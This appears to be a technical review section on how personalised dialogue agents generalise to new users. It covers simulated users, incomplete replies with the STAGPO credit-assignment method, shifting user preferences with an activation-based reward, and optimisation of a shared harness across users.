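Roboticists call this approach *domain randomisation*. They vary the textures, lighting and colours in a robot's simulator so that its policy learns to ignore them instead of memorising one environment, as *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) explains. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the idea to agents that use software tools, with noisy requests, decoy tools, misleading tool descriptions and temporary errors. No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a dialogue policy with a new name in each conversation and measures the effect on the generalisation gap. The closest evidence is the *Sonic the Hedgehog* experiment, in which hiding the scoreboard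 during training helped agents perform better on new levels.

Life stories would also have to change, because they can identify a user too. Hobbies are harder to deal with because they may also hint at personality. As in the swap tests, a developer could draw Khloe's hobbies from users with the same five deciding attributes, which would keep any such hints, or from all users, which would remove them. If the hobbies came from all users, the policy would learn to ignore them, even with new users whose hobbies could have helped it.

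Random details also don't change how people talk, so the policy could still do badly with someone who answers only half a question if nobody did that in training.

### More people and more kinds of people

Studies disagree about how much a larger training population helps. In *APM* (2026), a classifier that chose a response style for each user kept improving as the number of training users rose from 500 to 4,000, though it never matched a version that was given the right style. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) trained a network to generate a small set of personalised weights for each new user. Greater diversity among the training users improved its results, but adding users alone brought no significant gain. Perhaps extra users help only if they differ from those already in the training set.

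In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared training on many users with training on few, using WildChat, a collection of over a million real conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of user messages, the person asked for another attempt and gave feedback, such as a request for more creative ideas. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model revised the reply using this feedback and was trained to prefer the revision to the original. The model also received a persona, a list of up to five points about how that user liked the assistant to respond. Jin and colleagues call the approach Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI).

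Training on 1,268 users with a few interactions each worked better than training on a similar amount of data from ten users. This agrees with Barreto and colleagues' bound, which favours spreading comparisons over more people. But ten people probably also ask about fewer subjects, so the benefit may have come from more varied requests.

RLHI's main test doesn't show how well the method works for people absent from training. It covered 100 users, using each person's last five conversations for testing and the earlier ones to build the persona. Jin and colleagues reserved a fifth of WildChat for evaluation but don't say that they split it by person, so the same people may also have supplied training conversations.

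In this test, a judge model compared replies with ChatGPT's originals and preferred the trained model's personalisation 62.5% of the time, up from 39.8% before training. A version that rewrote replies without seeing users' feedback on them reached 54.6%, so about two-thirds of the improvement didn't depend on that feedback.

Simulated users can differ in more controlled ways. *Simulating Before Planning* (2025) describes a dialogue planner that tries to persuade people to donate to charity. Its designers created 16 personas by combining income, compassion, decision style and reluctance to donate. An earlier planner had succeeded with 82.5% of compassionate users but only 35.0% of dismissive ones, a difference not visible in the average success rate. The new planner raised overall success from 46.3% to 59.8%, but it also inferred each user's persona and predicted their reactions, so the improvement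 can't be attributed to varied training users alone.

The 80 test users were new, but they came from the same 16 personas as the training users. The designers wanted the planner to practise more with difficult personas, but their published formula adds one to a persona's sampling weight after a success and subtracts one after a failure. If their code follows the formula, the planner practised more with the easiest personas.

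### Users who leave things out

Suh and colleagues found that varied personas don't make up for unrealistic messages. For example, a simulated user can have an unusual personality and still answer every question in full.

Phan and colleagues tested agents with nine unfamiliar simulators. Replacing GPT-5.5 with their own simulator as the training user raised the agents' mean score from 26.1 to 29.5, and scores improved with all nine. A further training method raised the mean to 31.1. Each agent trained with a single simulator, so these results show that a better training user helps, but not whether having several would.

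In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only how much of the user's reply reached the agent. After a cooperative simulated customer wrote each reply, the program replaced each sentence, with a fixed probability, with the word "inaudible". The customer's goals and knowledge stayed the same, and the simulator had no record of which sentences the agent had missed.

The agents were small Qwen3.5 models that booked restaurants, hotels and trains in a benchmark called ToolWOZ. After training with customers whose replies arrived in full, the 4-billion-parameter policy succeeded in 85.5% of test dialogues. When 40% of sentences were missing, it succeeded in 74.6%. The 2-billion-parameter policy fell from 74.9% to 63.7%, so both lost about 11 points. On a set of retail customer-service tasks, the larger policy lost 12.7 points.

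Most of this loss was probably unrelated to overfitting. Both models lost 8.3 points on the booking tasks even before reinforcement learning, because booking is harder without knowing the date. When replies were incomplete, the trained policies also did better than the untrained models.

Training with customers who gave incomplete replies made little difference when Bao and colleagues used a standard algorithm. The larger policy scored 74.8% after this training, compared with 74.6% for the policy trained on full replies. Three runs of one configuration differed by as much as 6.1 points, so even somewhat larger differences could be due to chance.

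Asking more often didn't help either. When a prompt warned the agents that replies might be incomplete, they asked five times as often after a missing sentence, but their success changed by less than two points. Bao and colleagues then returned to 150 dialogues at the point where an important detail seemed to have disappeared. Asking once for that detail to be repeated recovered 41% of the improvement from restoring the original reply (25% in the 105 cases that passed a later check). Asking after every missing sentence recovered only 12%, so an agent has to recognise which missing details matter.

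### Comparing turns in the same situation

In the standard algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the agent makes several attempts at the same task. GRPO subtracts the mean reward $\mu$ across attempts from each attempt's reward $R_i$ and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation $\sigma$. Every turn in an attempt receives the same credit, so asking the user for a missing date is credited no differently from repeating a failed search in that attempt.

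Bao and colleagues' alternative, state-grouped policy optimization (STAGPO), has the agent write a hidden note before each action. The note records what the task needs, what is missing and what the agent has done about it. The training program uses these notes to find turns from different attempts that were in the same situation, then gives turn $t$ the credit

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma} + \frac{G_{i,t}-\bar G}{\sigma}$$

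Here $G_{i,t}$ is the attempt's final reward, discounted by the number of turns still to go, and $\bar G$ is its average over turns in the same situation. The program limits the second term to between −3 and 3 and leaves it out if fewer than three attempts reached the situation.

Suppose four of eight attempts at a booking succeed, so $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.5. The customer's date goes missing in four attempts, and one of those succeeds, compared with three of the other four. GRPO gives every turn in a successful attempt a credit of 1. If we ignore discounting, STAGPO gives 2.5 to the turn that led to a successful booking despite the missing date, and 1.5 to a successful turn when the date wasn't missing.

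In the booking task, the program groups turns by which details the agent knows, such as the area and the party size, but not by their values. It therefore can't put a turn in a separate group just because the customer is called Khloe, although the policy still sees her name.

The table gives success rates on ToolWOZ, where "incomplete" means that 40% of sentences are missing unless it gives another figure.

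| Replies in training | Replies in testing | GRPO, 2B | STAGPO, 2B | GRPO, 4B | STAGPO, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Incomplete | 72.0% | 76.8% | 74.8% | 81.5% |
| Incomplete | Incomplete (20% missing) | 74.3% | 81.5% | 80.5% | 85.2% |
| Incomplete | Complete | 78.7% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 87.1% |
| Complete | Incomplete | 63.7% | 72.9% | 74.6% | 80.8% |

STAGPO did better in every combination, but the last row is not an even comparison for the smaller model. That model's GRPO figure comes from an earlier part of the study, where GRPO trained on incomplete replies scored 62.1%. The same kind of training scored 72.0% under STAGPO's settings, so the settings may explain much of the 9-point difference.

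STAGPO also reduced the drop in score caused by missing details, but did not eliminate it. Policies trained on complete replies still lost 9.4 points (2B) and 7.3 points (4B) when the replies were missing sentences.

Because gpt-oss-120b played every customer, the transfer is to different amounts of missing information, not to people who behave differently in other ways. The agent can also see from the word "inaudible" that something is missing, whereas someone who forgets to mention an allergy gives no such warning.

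### Acting on preferences that may have changed

An assistant can know a user well and still give bad advice by acting on an outdated preference. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) tested how well models handle changes in preference. One of their simulated users, Beverley, normally books three-star hotels. While planning a reunion, she says she might spend more this time but hasn't decided. The assistant should check with her before suggesting another three-star hotel.

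Dey and colleagues use "strategy" to mean how a single reply treats a preference. The reply can act on the preference, confirm that it still holds, acknowledge that it has changed, offer alternatives or ask an open question. The researchers had annotators choose between replies in 500 dialogues to find out which strategies people prefer. They then tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on conversations with 250 simulated people in five languages.

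| State of the preference | People preferred acting on it | Models mainly acted on it | Models wrote an acceptable reply | Models picked an acceptable reply from four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.4% | 83% | 83.1% | 90.3% |
| Uncertain | 8.5% | 59% | 36.9% | 82.4% |
| Revised | 6.2% | 52% | 47.9% | 83.5% |

The models often acted on old preferences that were in doubt or had already changed. They were much better at picking a suitable reply than at writing one, though the last two columns aren't directly comparable because two of the four options were always acceptable, so guessing would score 50%. When Dey and colleagues told the models which strategy to use, they followed it in about 95% of replies, so the main difficulty was choosing a strategy. Prompts that explained the strategies, or stated how reliable each preference was, did not consistently improve the results.

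The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four open models. The classifiers correctly identified whether a preference was established, uncertain or revised 80.5% of the time (33.3% by chance), and which strategy the model was about to use 70.0% of the time (20% by chance). The two signals were almost unrelated, which suggests that the models encoded the uncertainty but didn't use it to choose a strategy.

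### Rewarding the choice inside the model

Dey and colleagues therefore added a reward for connecting the two. Let $h$ be the model's average activation over the first eight tokens of its reply, measured about 70% of the way through the network. A classifier turns $h$ into a probability for each of the five strategies, $P(\cdot \mid h)$, and the added reward is

$$r_{\text{link}} = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,\mathrm{Pref}(s)\big)$$

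where $\mathrm{Pref}(s)$ is the share of people who preferred each strategy when the preference was in state $s$. Training adds 0.1 times this reward to an ordinary reward for the finished reply. Every ten steps, the researchers refit the classifier so that it keeps up with changes in the model.

When Beverley's preference is uncertain, people are almost evenly split between confirming it, asking an open question and offering alternatives. If the classifier gives 80% to acting on the preference and 5% to each of the other strategies, the loss is 0.15. If it gives 80% to confirming instead, the loss is 0.06. Even a good choice has some loss because the target is a mixture of strategies.

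The table below gives the share of replies with an acceptable strategy, averaged over the four open models. Neither test set includes training users.

| Training | New people, familiar conversational style | New people, different conversational style | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 48.0% | 2.5 points |
| GRPO with the ordinary reward | 67.0% | 55.5% | 11.5 points |
| GRPO with the added reward | 72.0% | 65.5% | 6.5 points |

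The added reward also narrowed the gap in how often a simulated user accepted the reply, from 7.5 to 5.0 points.

Both test sets consist of new people, so neither figure is a generalisation gap in the sense used for the exercise task. The sets differ mainly in which models generated them. Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek models generated the training conversations and the first test set, while Claude and Gemini generated the second. Comparing the two figures therefore can't show whether a model had memorised its training users.

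The results of Dey and colleagues suggest another kind of overfitting. The gap between the familiar and unfamiliar styles was only 2.5 points before training, so ordinary training taught the models something that worked best in the style they had trained on. The added reward then improved results by 10 points in the unfamiliar style and by 5 in the familiar one. Dey and colleagues hypothesise that it made the models less reliant on surface cues, but they didn't test this by altering those cues. Their method also requires a label for whether each preference is established, uncertain or revised, which simulated conversations have but conversations with real people don't.

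### Optimising code across users

*HYPERHARNESS* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model's weights fixed, so training can't store users' names in them. It instead optimises the *harness*, the code that selects which parts of a user's history the model sees and adds guidance on how to use them.

Their system has a shared generator, made up of prompts and code. It organises a user's history and asks a language model to write a small program for that user. A second process, also run by a language model, proposes changes to the generator. Each new version writes fresh programs for a group of training users and replaces the old version only if it scores higher on

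$$J(S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N} m_u(h_u)$$

where $S$ is the generator, $h_u$ is the program it writes for user $u$, and $m_u$ is that program's score on the user's tasks. For a new user, the finished generator writes one program from their history, without any test questions or scores.

A trick that helps only one of 25 training users adds a twenty-fifth of its benefit to the average, whereas a better way of searching histories can help all of them. Averaging doesn't rule out memorisation, since the exercise policy also learned from rewards across many users and still memorised. But developers can read the generator, so they would easily find a list of names and answers in it.

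Tan and colleagues optimised the generator on 25 users from PersonaMemv3, a test of personalised assistance, and tested it on 75 others. With Qwen3.5-9B as the answering model, it scored 54.5, compared with 48.6 for the best competing method. Part of the improvement came from leaving out irrelevant personal details.

A harder test clustered users by their histories and kept the test clusters out of training. The optimised generator still beat all six other methods on PersonaMemv3 and on Mem-PAL, where the model must choose solutions that suit the user's preferences. This held for both answering models, with leads of up to 4.2 and 6.0 points respectively. Tan and colleagues believe the generator had learned general habits, such as separating lasting preferences from incidental behaviour.

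Transfer was weak on the third dataset, MemoryCD, where the task is to predict people's ratings, rankings and reviews of home products from their histories with books, electronics and beauty products. With both answering models, the optimised generator did worse than giving the model a long stretch of the user's history. With the smaller model, it also did worse than the unoptimised generator. Tan and colleagues suggest that its search rules had become too specialised to cope with new kinds of user and new kinds of product at once.
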